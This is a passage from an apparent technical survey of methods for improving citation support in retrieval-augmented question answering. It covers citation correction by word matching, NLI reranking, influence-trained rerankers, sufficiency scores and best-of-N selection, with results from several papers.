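Simply requiring the cited passage to contain the answer raised the support rate by 12.3 points for the generator that read 50 passages and by 6.2 points for PaLM. That is about 60 to 65 percent of the detector's improvement over the retriever's top passage, assuming the likelier reading of the retrieve-then-read result. This rule needs a good retriever, since the support rate rose only from 47.8 to 49.1 percent when BM25 supplied the 50 passages for PaLM's answers.

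Nobody knows how many of these systems' answers could have had a supporting passage, because the raters saw only the passage that each system cited. Bohnet and colleagues included the reranked variants partly to estimate this number. Their estimates are probably too low, since the detector must have missed some good passages, and the raters rated its choices lower than its own scores would suggest.

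### Word matching as an alternative

Later work has also found that simple word matching is hard to beat at this task. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) tested several ways to correct the citations of a question-answering product at Amazon. The software splits an answer into "factual points", each ending in one or more citations. If a point has two citations, the software replaces them with citations to the two retrieved documents that best match the point.

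The simplest method counts the words that the factual point shares with each document. A variant adds a little of the retriever's original score, so that documents relevant to the question have a slight advantage:

$$f = 0.8\times\text{word match}+0.2\times\text{retrieval score}.$$

Other methods compare words by meaning. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and the software matches each word in the factual point to the closest word in the document. Maheshwari and colleagues tried this with an off-the-shelf model and with one they trained on pairs of documents, only one of which supported a given point. They also asked a language model which document was the best source.

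Two human auditors who knew the subject checked the answers to 50 questions, which took them two and a half days per method. The paper gives only changes relative to the uncorrected system. The software processed 90 percent of factual points within the processing times given.

| Method | Change in facts correctly cited | Time per factual point |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | +12.0% | 0.014 s |
| Shared words and retrieval score | +13.6% | 0.015 s |
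| Word meanings, off-the-shelf model | +3.2% | 0.389 s |
| Word meanings, trained model | +13.7% | 0.389 s |
| Asking a language model | +7.0% | 1.586 s |

The trained model was no better than counting words and adding the retrieval score, and it took about 26 times as long. With only 50 questions, small differences in this table aren't meaningful, but a large advantage for the trained model would probably have shown up. None of these methods is an NLI detector of the kind Muller and colleagues used, so the test doesn't show whether one would have done better. The language model's poor result may be due to its prompt, which asked for a document number and didn't allow for any reasoning.

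Correction can make citations worse when the generator already cites well. The results above are for a generator that the paper calls Model C. Model B, which is newer, correctly cited 14.9 percent more facts than Model C without correction. Word matching with the retrieval score reduced that lead to 10.7 percent, presumably by replacing good citations with worse ones. The trained model left the lead almost unchanged, at 15.0 percent. One precaution is to check the existing citation first and look for another only if it fails.

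Goo and colleagues built their citation guard this way. When the detector rejects a citation, BM25 ranks the other passages, and the detector checks the best match before the software moves the citation to it. In one of their examples, an AI research tool wrote that certain attacks "are used to identify sensitive information leakage" and cited a passage that only said word embeddings are trained on potentially sensitive data. BM25's best match described how machine learning models leak information and an attack that reveals it. The detector accepted this passage, so the software moved the citation and left the sentence unchanged.

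This division of work makes sense because BM25 is the better of the two at finding the right passage but can't distinguish support from contradiction. Goo and colleagues also tested four generators on finding the right passage for an answer. Two Gemma models ranked it first 74 and 76 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for BM25 and 51 and 52 percent for two Qwen models.

Gemma's advantage came entirely from answers that shared few words with the passage. On the half of the examples with the most words in common, BM25 and the better Gemma model both scored 89 percent. On the quarter with the fewest, BM25 scored 30 percent and Gemma 53 percent. Word matching should therefore be enough when the generator stays close to the wording of its sources, such as when an answer repeats a name or a date, but it should do badly when the generator paraphrases freely or draws a conclusion from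 several facts.

A test on scanned documents supports the same conclusion. Qian, Wang and colleagues (*AtomCite*, 2026) collected 928 citations to pages of forms, letters and reports, and deliberately made about two thirds of them wrong. They compared their own system, AtomCite, which uses a large language model to read the page images, with their reimplementation of CiteFix. When a citation gave the wrong page but the right one was within two pages, CiteFix found the right page 80.5 percent of the time, and AtomCite 68 to 73 percent.

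But CiteFix can only replace one citation with another, so it can't handle a claim that no page supports. After correction, only 50 percent of its citations were right, compared with 87 to 90 percent for AtomCite, which could also remove claims. Word matching seems adequate for finding the best available passage, but not for deciding whether that passage is good enough.

### The cost of scoring the pool

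This kind of detector needs a lot of computation, partly because it reads the question, answer and passage together. A retriever that represents passages as lists of numbers can calculate those lists once, in advance, and reuse them for every question. The detector can't start until the generator has written the answer, and almost none of its computation can be reused for the next question.

To choose a source from 50 passages of 150 words each, an 11-billion-parameter model has to process about 7,500 words, even if the answer is only two words long. An answer of ten sentences, each needing its own citation, requires 500 separate judgements and 75,000 words. Making many of these judgements at once can shorten the user's wait, but it doesn't reduce the amount of computation. Bohnet and colleagues don't report how long their reranking took.

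At the speeds in Maheshwari and colleagues' experiment, word matching would take about 0.15 seconds to process an answer with ten factual points one after another. The language model would take about 16 seconds, a noticeable delay in a chat product. Fast correction can also save money by improving the results of a less expensive model. Without correction, Model A correctly cited only 5.4 percent more facts than Model C, although it cost 12 times as much and was about three times slower. Adding word matching and the retrieval score improved Model C's results by 13.6 percent.

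Smaller detectors need less compute for each judgement, and a system can save more by filtering the passages first with a faster method. In Goo and colleagues' test, the labelled passage was among BM25's top five 87 percent of the time. A system could run the detector on only those five, which would cut the number of judgements by 90 percent for a pool of 50. In the other 13 percent of cases, the right passage would not reach the detector. Most of these cases are probably the paraphrases and inferences for which a detector is most useful.

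### When no passage supports the answer

Systems differ widely in how often the pool contains a better passage. Maheshwari and colleagues examined four generators and found that, of the facts auditors couldn't verify from the cited document, between 67 and 91 percent were in another document the system had retrieved, depending on the generator. In Goo and colleagues' audit of AI research tools, by contrast, most of the genuinely unsupported claims had no support in any of the passages provided. CORA is closer to the second case. Engineers can find out which case applies to their system by having people check a sample of failed citations against the whole pool, which is worth doing before they invest in a better detector.

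When even the best passage scores below the threshold, the simplest remedy is to withhold the answer or mark it as unverified. Withholding answers can raise the support rate among those that users see, but they see fewer answers. If CORA used a perfect detector to withhold every unsupported answer, only 41 percent of its answers would remain. In Japanese, it would also withhold almost half of the answers that exactly matched the reference.

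A real detector also makes mistakes. Qian and colleagues' system deleted or damaged about 8 percent of the correct claims in their test while removing the unsupported ones. They warn that a mistaken removal deletes true content, and a mistaken replacement can attach a made-up claim to a plausible page. When the text and image of a page give conflicting results, their system keeps the claim and flags it. Goo and colleagues are more cautious and never delete anything. In one of their examples, a tool generated the claim that a certain kind of training "may require further supervised or RL-based alignment", but neither the cited passage nor any other mentioned this. The guard left the sentence in place and labeled it unverified, for a person to review.

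A system can also search again with the answer added to the query. The first search for the lighthouse question could only look for passages about the lighthouse and its lamp. Adding "1871" favours passages that mention the year, such as B, although it also favours C. Bohnet and colleagues' post-hoc system relies entirely on this kind of search. With the detector's help, it found support for 59 percent of PaLM's answers. They also trained PaLM to write the address of a Wikipedia page along with its answer, and used BM25 to choose a paragraph from that page. This gave a support rate of 46 percent without searching the whole collection.

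A second search raises the maximum achievable support rate without changing the answer. However, a search that includes the answer tends to find passages that agree with it. If the generator had written "1874", the second search would be more likely to find the travel blog, or another page that repeats the mistake, than the newspaper report that would have corrected it. On the open web, almost any claim has a page that supports it, so the support rate could rise considerably without the answers becoming more trustworthy.

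A more radical remedy is to add documents to the collection. In *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment*, Zur, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite or summarise existing passages for a particular question. They tested this on 3,610 questions and a copy of Wikipedia, using Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 to generate the answers.

Zur and colleagues first compared two ways to choose a citation. BM25's top passage supported 14.7 percent of Llama 2's answers and 18.0 percent of Llama 3's. Choosing the best of 50 passages with an NLI detector raised these figures to 43.0 and 46.0 percent. These gains are much larger than those Bohnet and colleagues found with human raters. Some of the difference is probably an artefact, because Zur and colleagues used the same kind of detector to choose the passages and to judge them.

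With the answers unchanged, adding the new passages helped only a little. The rate rose from 43.0 to at most 47.6 percent for Llama 2, and from 46.0 to 47.6 percent for Llama 3. Even these gains came under favourable conditions, because the researchers chose which existing passages to rewrite by using the known correct answers, which a working system wouldn't have.

The largest figure in the paper, 74.5 percent, comes from a different setup where Llama 2 was also given the new passages before it answered. When Zur and colleagues checked the original passage behind each machine-written one, the rate fell to 39.6 percent. In nearly half of the apparently supported cases, the detector accepted the rewritten passage but not its source. The rewriting may have stated clearly something that the original only implied, or it may have added something that wasn't there. A reader who follows the citation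 to a machine-written page can't easily tell which.

The rise from 47.6 to 74.5 percent also shows how much the result depends on what the generator reads. The share of Llama 2's answers that contained the correct answer rose too, from 35.2 to 57.3 percent. Choosing different citations after the answers were written could not have made them more accurate.

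## Reranking passages before the answer is written

Reranking the retrieved passages before passing them to the generator can change the answer as well as the citation. In the lighthouse example, a generator given the travel blog but not the newspaper will probably output "1874".

An attribution detector needs an answer to score, and none exists yet. Engineers can have the generator draft an answer, rerank the passages by how well they support it, and then have the generator write a new answer. They can also score whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Or they can train a reranker to predict, from the question and passage alone, how much the passage will influence the generator.

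### Reranking by support for a draft

The generator first writes a draft $a_0$, either from the retriever's top passages or without any passages. The detector scores every passage in the pool against the draft, and the generator writes its final answer from the passages with the highest scores $s(q,a_0,p)$. This requires a second run of the generator and a run of the detector over the whole pool.

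Reranking also depends heavily on the draft. If the draft wrongly says "1874", the travel blog comes first and the newspaper may not reach the generator, so the final answer will probably repeat the mistake. When a short draft is already right, choosing a better citation for it would work almost as well as generating a second answer. A second answer is more likely to be worth generating when the draft is long and only partly right.

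In a related technique, HyDE, a language model drafts a passage that might answer the question, and the retriever looks for real passages that resemble the draft. *LLatrieval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compared HyDE with ordinary rerankers, with ChatGPT as the generator and citation F1, the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision, as the measure. On questions that need a long explanation, HyDE raised citation F1 from 50.9 to 66.7, slightly above the best ordinary reranker at 64.8. On questions whose answer is a list of names from different documents, HyDE lowered the score from 24.0 to 23.4, while ordinary rerankers reached 27 to 30. A draft that names only two or three items may pull the search towards those and away from the rest.

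Drafts are least helpful when the generator knows nothing about the subject. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) paired cases where the passages contained enough information to answer the question with similar cases where they did not. They had a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) write an answer in each case and scored how well the passages supported it. The case with enough information got the higher score 93 percent of the time on recent Wikipedia articles, but only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, on invented news stories that the model could not have memorised. A larger model might do better. Neither experiment tested the full method, which reranks passages by how well they support a draft and then generates a second answer, so the gain from it remains uncertain.

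### Scoring whether the passages suffice

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, avoid the need for a draft by asking a different question. A detector checks whether passages support a particular answer. They call a set of passages *P* sufficient for a question *q* if it supports some plausible answer:

$$\text{sufficient}(q,P)\iff \exists\,a \text{ such that } a \text{ is a plausible answer to } q \text{ given } P.$$

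A "plausible" answer here is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, whether or not it is true. Passages B and D are each sufficient for the lighthouse question, although they give different years. Together they are insufficient, because Joren and colleagues count contradictory information as insufficient. Adding a passage can therefore make a sufficient set insufficient, and the label doesn't indicate which passage to trust.

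On 115 difficult examples labelled by people, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question 93 percent of the time, without seeing an answer. A T5-11B NLI detector was right 83 percent of the time, or on 12 fewer examples, even though it had the reference answer. It missed more of the sufficient sets, as one would expect of a model that checks only one of the possible answers. But Gemini's yes-or-no labels can't rank a pool of passages, and Joren and colleagues left a graded score for ranking to future work.

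Chen and colleagues built a score called RINSE to estimate whether passages contain enough evidence to answer a question. It combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer, and whether a 1.5-billion-parameter model's internal state resembles its state when it reads sufficient evidence. In paired cases from six datasets, RINSE scored the sufficient passages higher than the insufficient ones 84 percent of the time on average. Scoring passages by their support for a draft answer did so 65 percent of the time, and asking GPT-6 Luna directly did so 78 percent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-6 Luna because it gave only yes-or-no labels, which often produced ties, and each tie counted as half a success.

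RINSE scores a whole set of passages, so it is better suited to choosing between sets, or deciding whether to search again, than to ranking individual passages. When one retriever had found all the necessary passages and another had not, RINSE picked the right five-passage set 81 percent of the time. It worked less well for deciding whether to run the generator. Across twelve generators, it cut the share of unanswerable questions answered from 64 to 51 percent, but also cut the share of answerable questions answered from 86 to 78 percent.

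Li and colleagues had already used a sufficiency check to control the search. ChatGPT goes through the candidates in batches, keeps the five passages that best support an answer, and then judges whether they are enough. If not, it writes a passage containing the missing information, searches with that, and selects again, for up to four rounds. The system's citation F1 averaged 55.6 over three datasets, compared with 50.2 for the best ordinary reranker.

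Most of that improvement came from the selection. On the questions with lists of names, citation F1 rose from 24.0 to 32.3 after one round of selection and to 34.4 with the full procedure. The check did identify the difficult cases, though. Citation F1 was 36.6 for questions whose passages passed and 9.1 for those whose passages failed, and another search raised the 9.1 to 21.1.

Even a perfect sufficiency score wouldn't guarantee a supported answer, because the generator may misread or ignore good passages. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 often gave wrong answers when the passages were sufficient. The models also answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time when the passages were insufficient. As with CORA, many of these correct answers probably came from training or lucky guesses.

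### Training a reranker on influence

A reranker can instead learn from the generator's behaviour. Elganayni and Saleh (2026), in *Re-Ranking Through an Attribution Lens for Citation Quality in Legal QA*, did this in four steps. The first three happen once, before the system goes into use.

For each training question, the retriever supplies ten passages and the generator writes an answer. The software then removes one or two passages at a time and recalculates the probability the generator assigns to the same answer. Here are invented results for the answer "1871", with one passage removed at a time.

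| Passage removed | Probability of "1871" | Log-probability | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | −0.2 | |
| A, visitor guide | 82% | −0.2 | 0 |
| B, local newspaper | 20% | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| C, harbour board history | 50% | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| D, travel blog | 90% | −0.1 | +0.1 |

B has the most influence. C also has a good deal, even though it doesn't support the answer, and D makes the answer slightly less probable.

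Next, the software fits a linear model to the log-probabilities from all the removals:

$$\log P(a\mid q,\text{remaining passages})\approx\beta_0+\sum_i\beta_i v_i.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if passage *i* is still in the pool and 0 if the software has removed it, and $\beta_i$ is the passage's influence score. Removing passages in pairs helps when two contain the same fact. If a second newspaper repeated B's report, removing either passage alone might change nothing, but removing both would make "1871" much less probable, and the linear model would attribute some of the influence to each.

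The third step is to train a *cross-encoder*, a model that takes two texts as one input, so it can compare them word by word, and outputs a single score. Elganayni and Saleh took a cross-encoder with only 22 million parameters, already trained to judge relevance, and trained it further to predict the influence scores. Its input is the question and one passage, without the answer, so it can only learn which kinds of passage tend to influence answers to which kinds of question.

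When a new question arrives, the retriever fetches 50 passages, the cross-encoder scores them all, and the generator reads the top ten. Scoring takes about 80 milliseconds, less than 1 percent of the time needed to answer a question.

### Results on legal questions

Elganayni and Saleh used 1,116 questions about the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, each with an expert answer that cites particular paragraphs of judgments. They split the questions into five folds and tested on each fold after training on the other four, so no reranker saw its test questions during training. The two generators, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, are small and rather old as of 2026.

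The main measure is citation faithfulness, the share of sentences with citations that the cited passages, when joined, support. Unlike citation recall, it ignores sentences without citations. The table also shows how closely the generator's citations match the experts'. The ordinary reranker is the same cross-encoder without the influence training.

| Generator and measure | No reranker | Ordinary reranker | Trained on the other generator | Trained on the same generator |
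|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, citation faithfulness | 74.76 | 76.44 | 76.92 | 79.78 |
| Llama-3-8B, citation faithfulness | 72.80 | 74.34 | 74.12 | 75.50 |
| Mistral-7B, match with experts | 54.65 | 57.35 | 57.83 | 61.32 |
| Llama-3-8B, match with experts | 50.25 | 52.24 | 53.14 | 55.97 |

The full gain in citation faithfulness was 5.0 points for Mistral and 2.7 for Llama. The ordinary reranker produced 33 percent of that gain for Mistral and 57 percent for Llama, so influence training added the remaining 3.3 points for Mistral and 1.2 for Llama. Elganayni and Saleh don't give margins of error. As a rough guide, a rate near 75 percent measured on 1,116 independent yes-or-no outcomes has a standard error of 1.3 points, so Llama's extra 1.2 points could easily be chance.

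A reranker trained on one generator kept 43 to 49 percent of this gain when used with the other. This is little evidence of transfer, because the ordinary reranker did about as well without influence training, and slightly better for Llama. The transferred rerankers did match the experts' citations slightly better than the ordinary one, by 0.5 and 0.9 points.

The two generators' influence scores correlated at 0.48, while the two trained rerankers' scores correlated at 0.86. Elganayni and Saleh conclude that training removes each generator's peculiarities and leaves a shared signal of relevance. This may be partly true, but both rerankers started from the same model and trained on the same questions, which would make their scores similar anyway.

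Reranking hardly improved the answers. Mistral's answers contained 13.8 percent of the experts' statements, up from 13.3 percent, and Llama's contained 11.4 percent, up from 11.3 percent. The paragraphs that experts had cited moved from an average rank of 37 out of 50 to 11 or 12, but F1 for citing exactly those paragraphs rose by only about half a point, to 9.4 for Mistral and 10.3 for Llama. For many questions, the expert's paragraph was probably not among the 50 candidates, or the generator received it and didn't cite it.

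All of these measures were automatic. The measure of citation faithfulness used an NLI detector based on T5-11B. No lawyer assessed the answers, though Elganayni and Saleh acknowledge that this is still necessary.

The ordinary reranker was also a weak baseline. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tested Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which has over 300 times as many parameters. With the generator reading the same amount of text, it led to better answers than ranking by similarity alone, and its advantage was greatest when that amount was large. An ordinary reranker of this size might achieve more of the gain on legal questions without influence training.

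Irany and Akwafuo (2026), in *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reranked passages from five biomedical documents, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 then used to answer 25 questions. A judge model found support for all 200 claims in the answers. They didn't run the system without the reranker, so it's unclear whether reranking helped. Claude might have done as well with the passages in their original order, especially since it was told to use only the passages and make one claim per sentence.

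The sample is also too small to rule out a fairly high failure rate. Claims in the same answer aren't independent, so it is safer to count the 25 answers, none of which failed. If 11 percent of answers contained an unsupported claim, a sample of 25 would still include no such answers about 5 percent of the time. The answers contained no citations, so the judge checked only whether support existed somewhere in the retrieved passages. Irany and Akwafuo describe the work as a pilot study.

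### When influence and support agree

The legal reranker is trained to predict influence, which is how much less probable the answer becomes when a passage is removed. Its training doesn't measure support, which is whether a reader could conclude the answer from the passage. A passage has both when the generator takes a fact from it and reports that fact correctly. This is most likely when the generator can't answer without the passages and only one of them contains the answer. Detailed legal questions put to a small generator fit these conditions fairly well, which may explain why training on influence also raised measured support.

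A passage can influence the answer without supporting it, as C does, or support the answer with little influence on it. If the generator had memorised the lighthouse's history, B would have a low influence score even though it supports "1871". A passage that the generator consistently misreads could have the highest influence score, and a reranker trained on these scores would learn to rank similar passages first.

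In one of the legal examples, the question was about the criteria for disclosing electronic data in criminal cases, and why the defence should help to set them. Eight of the retriever's top ten passages were about balancing press freedom against privacy, apparently because they shared words such as "criteria" with the question. Mistral presented the press-freedom factors as if they were rules of criminal disclosure.

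The trained reranker moved the most important judgment, *Sigurður Einarsson v. Iceland*, from eighth place to first, and the new answer began with the right rule. But the reranker also moved a paragraph on removing results from search engines from 23rd place to second, and Mistral wrote about that too. That paragraph influenced the answer and may well support the sentence that cites it, but it has nothing to do with criminal disclosure.

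### Influence on the correct answer

Another problem with this training is that it measures influence on the generator's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the generator answers "1874", the travel blog gets the high score. Two earlier methods instead measure influence on the known correct answer.

Deng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Guided Context Selection for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, remove one passage at a time and record the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

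$$\phi_i=v(P)-v(P\setminus\{p_i\}).$$

Here *v* is the highest log-probability the generator assigns to any accepted answer. Calculating $\phi_i$ therefore requires the correct answer, which isn't available for a new question, so the system uses a small model trained to predict $\phi_i$ and keeps the passages with positive predictions. About 80 percent of passages had almost no influence.

Selecting passages this way raised Llama-3-8B's exact match from 37.0 to 42.5 percent on a set of questions typed into Google, while an ordinary reranker reached 39.1 percent. Using the true values of $\phi_i$, which requires knowing the correct answers, gave 45.8 percent. The method made almost no difference on a dataset of long answers.

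SCARLet, from *Training a Utility-based Retriever Through Shared Context Attribution for Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the legal experiment in its calculations. It removes random groups of passages and fits a linear model, but it records the generator's score for the words of the correct answer. It then uses the passages with high and low influence to train a retriever, which can bring new passages into the pool.

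Xu and colleagues tested SCARLet on ten datasets with two generators. Training BGE, a strong existing retriever, with SCARLet improved 15 of the 20 results. With Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 41.6 to 47.0 percent on questions that need facts from several passages, but fell from 83.5 to 81.3 percent on one fact-checking dataset. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on scientific claims fell from 70.6 to 62.3 percent.

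Neither Deng and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues measured citations. For improving accuracy, influence on the correct answer is a better training signal than influence on any answer, but a passage can influence the correct answer without supporting it. The harbour board history could count as helpful simply because it makes "1871" more probable.

### Questions that need several passages

A reranker that scores passages one at a time can discard a necessary passage when the answer depends on several. For example, answering how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out requires his date of birth and the album's release date. If these are in separate passages, the one with his date of birth may not mention the album, so its relevance score could be low.

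*Faithful in Steps* (Liu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) describes QDRAG, which breaks the question into simpler ones before reranking. For the Harrison example, these would ask for the name of the album, its release date and his date of birth. QDRAG asks a language model whether each passage is relevant to each simpler question, and uses the probability that the model answers "Yes" as the passage's score for that question. If the scores for a simpler question don't clearly favour any passage, that question gets a larger share of the places in the final selection.

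In the more capable version, each simpler question also triggers its own search. Liu and colleagues trained the model that generates these questions by rewarding sets that retrieved more of the necessary passages. They tested the system on questions about text and images, and used a judge model to check whether the cited sources supported each answer. The figures below are for generators with 7 billion parameters.

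| Dataset and measure | No reranker | Ordinary reranker | QDRAG with new searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMQA, supported answers | 38.2% | 48.1% | 57.5% |
| MMQA, exact match | 42.4% | 45.9% | 49.2% |
| WebQA, supported answers | 33.0% | 39.0% | 59.9% |
| WebQA, exact match | 57.8% | 57.6% | 61.7% |

The judge and the generator were both Qwen models, so the absolute figures may be too high, but this should affect all three columns similarly. A stronger generator can also do well without the reranker. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the unfiltered passages, had 68.4 percent of its answers supported on MMQA, compared with at most 65.6 percent for QDRAG with the same retriever. But a version of QDRAG with a stronger retriever reached 74.7 percent.

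Reranking accounts for only part of QDRAG's advantage. In a simpler version that didn't search again, breaking up the question raised the share of supported answers from 48.8 to 52.6 percent on MMQA and from 41.9 to 45.8 percent on WebQA. The much larger gains in the table probably came mostly from passages that were missing from the original pool.

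## Choosing among several answers by their support score

A generator can write an unsupported answer even when it has the right passages. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a second run on the same passages may give a better answer. *Best-of-N* sampling generates N answers, each with its own citations, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classes this as reranking, since it needs no further training. The same work warns that a flawed score can make the selected answers worse.

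### What a support score selects

With a detector as the scorer, the system returns the answer and citation

$$(\hat a,\hat c)=\arg\max_{i\in\{1,\dots,N\}} s(q,a_i,c_i).$$

Choosing among several answers (best-of-N) changes what the user is told, while choosing a passage for a finished answer changes only the citation. The detector scores each sentence of an answer against its cited passage without seeing the question. The four answers below are invented, and all respond to the question of when keepers first lit the lamp at Carrow Point.

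| Answer | Cites | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| The lighthouse was first lit in 1871. | C, harbour board history | 0.38 |
| Keepers first lit the lamp in March 1871. | B, local newspaper | 0.96 |
| The light has shone since 1874. | D, travel blog | 0.97 |
| The lighthouse is 31 metres tall. | A, visitor guide | 0.98 |

The system returns the height of the lighthouse, which has excellent support but doesn't answer the question. Engineers can put the question into the hypothesis, as Muller and colleagues did, which would bring the height's score close to 0. The system would then return 1874, which is false, because its score is 0.01 higher than the true answer's.

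These small differences matter because a yes-or-no verdict would leave three of the four answers tied. *Improving JEV Entailment Reranking with Span Readouts and Selective Adaptation* (2026) describes a current reranker that avoids such ties. It checks each candidate answer in a separate request and picks the one with the highest probability of entailment, even if "entailment" is the most likely label for several of them.

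How much best-of-N can help depends on how much the answers to the same question vary. Suppose the generator writes a supported answer to question *j* with probability $p_j$, independently each time. With a perfect detector, the expected support rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_j)^N\right].$$

If every $p_j$ is 0.5, a single answer is supported 50 percent of the time and the best of four is supported 94 percent of the time. But if the generator always gives supported answers to half of the questions and never does for the rest, the rate stays at 50 percent for any N.

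The method also requires a lot of computation. Choosing a citation for a finished answer takes one run of the generator, whereas best-of-64 takes 64. Running these in parallel can save time, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

### Four answers from ChatGPT

The best-known experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used generators that are now obsolete. They are still worth studying because people checked the selected answers, which is rare in later experiments.

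Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT five passages per question, sampled four answers and kept the one with the highest automatically measured citation recall. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous questions that need several short answers, ELI5 has "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, and QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list of names. Correctness is roughly the share of the reference answer's content that appears in the system's answer. Each cell below gives the percentage for a single answer, then for the answer chosen from four.

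| Dataset | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.4 → 40.2 | 73.6 → 84.8 | 72.5 → 81.6 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 → 11.4 | 51.1 → 69.3 | 50.0 → 67.8 |
| QAMPARI | 20.8 → 22.8 | 20.5 → 21.2 | 20.9 → 21.4 |

Citation recall rose by 11.2 points on ASQA and 18.2 on ELI5, while correctness barely changed. This isn't surprising, since citation recall doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. On QAMPARI, even the citations hardly improved. The five passages contained less than a third of the names needed, so the four candidate lists may have had much the same gaps and errors.

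A stronger generator gave a similar result. Li and Ng (2024), in *Think&Cite*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. On ELI5, citation recall rose from 53.1 to 68.2 percent, while correctness fell from 20.3 to 19.4 percent. The results for the other two datasets are harder to use because the figures for single GPT-4o answers are identical to those Gao and colleagues published for GPT-4. The comparison may therefore be between two different models.

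Gao and colleagues used the same detector to select the answers and to measure the improvement, so they also had paid raters judge a random sample of 100 questions. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Measure | Detector | Human raters | Share of gain confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, citation recall | 75.3 → 83.9 | 74.7 → 79.3 | 53% |
| ELI5, citation recall | 52.8 → 63.0 | 50.8 → 59.7 | 87% |
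| ASQA, citation precision | 74.4 → 80.8 | 76.6 → 81.9 | 83% |
| ELI5, citation precision | 50.4 → 60.6 | 52.4 → 60.6 | 80% |

Choosing the answer with the highest support score raised citation recall by 8.6 points on ASQA and 10.2 on ELI5 when the detector measured it, but by 4.6 and 8.9 points when raters did. Before selection, the detector's estimates of recall were within about 2 points of the raters'. After selection, they were too high by 4.6 points on ASQA and 3.3 on ELI5, partly because the highest of several scores tends to be an overestimate.

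The exact shares are very uncertain. With 100 answers, the standard error of a rate near 75 percent could be as much as 4.3 points, about the size of the confirmed gain on ASQA. The detector's gain on ELI5 was also 10.2 points in the sample but 18.2 on the full test set. Still, all four human measurements improved, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than the detector's figures. Raters found the selected answers about as useful as the others.

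Selecting by citation recall could also favour short answers. If each sentence independently has a 75 percent chance of support, a one-sentence answer gets a perfect score 75 percent of the time, but a four-sentence answer does so only $0.75^4$, or 32 percent, of the time. Copying also makes it easier to score well. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that a support checker rejected sentences that models wrote themselves more than three times as often as sentences they copied. If either problem had been severe on ASQA, correctness would have fallen further.

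### GopherCite and human preferences

A score that measures more than support can penalise answers that are well supported but useless. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built such a score for GopherCite, a question-answering system from Google's DeepMind, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). GopherCite's generator has 280 billion parameters and writes an answer followed by a quotation from a web page. The software restricts the generator's word choice inside the quotation so that the quotation matches the page exactly.

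For each question, Google Search supplies several pages. The generator writes N answers, each from a single page, cycling through the pages. A *reward model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer, scores each answer together with its quotation, and the system returns the highest-scoring pair.

The reward model has 7 billion parameters, and Menick and colleagues trained it on 33,242 pairs of answers. For each pair, raters recorded whether each answer was *plausible*, meaning a reasonable and on-topic reply, and whether its quotation supported it. They then chose the answer they preferred. The model learns scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ that predict this choice:

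$$P(\text{rater prefers answer 1})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

It also learns to predict whether an answer is both supported and plausible. Like the raters, it gets only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so it may fail to detect when a quotation is misleading out of context.

Menick and colleagues tested two versions of the generator. They fine-tuned one on answers that raters had judged both supported and plausible. They trained the other further with *reinforcement learning*, in which the generator writes answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The table shows the percentage of answers that a majority of raters found both supported and plausible. The 90 percent confidence intervals extend 6 to 8 percentage points either way.

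| Questions | Generator | One answer | Best of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (typed into Google) | Fine-tuned | 50.4% | 80.0% (N = 64) |
| Natural Questions | With reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% (N = 64) |
| ELI5 | Fine-tuned | 36.4% | 57.9% (N = 64) |
| ELI5 | With reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 66.9% (N = 16) |

Selection improved every result by 13.9 to 29.6 points. These gains aren't circular like those in the ChatGPT experiment, because people judged the answers and the reward model only selected them. However, the choice of N makes the results look slightly better, since Menick and colleagues reported results for the values that had worked best in their own tests.

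Reinforcement learning improved single answers by about 10 points on both datasets. When the best of several answers was selected by support score, it still helped on ELI5, but on Natural Questions the generator trained without it did better. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answers to each question more alike, leaving less to choose from. In the earlier formula, it may have pushed many of the probabilities $p_j$ towards 0 or 1. They also used a larger share of ELI5 questions for reinforcement learning, which may have made the generator worse at short factual answers.

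The ELI5 results fit the second explanation better. Selection improved the two generators by almost the same amount there, 21.5 and 20.6 points, so any loss of variety can't have mattered much. The difference of 5.2 points on Natural Questions could also be due to chance, since it is smaller than its standard error of about 5.5. But Menick and colleagues note that OpenAI's WebGPT, a similar system, had shown the same pattern, which makes chance less plausible.

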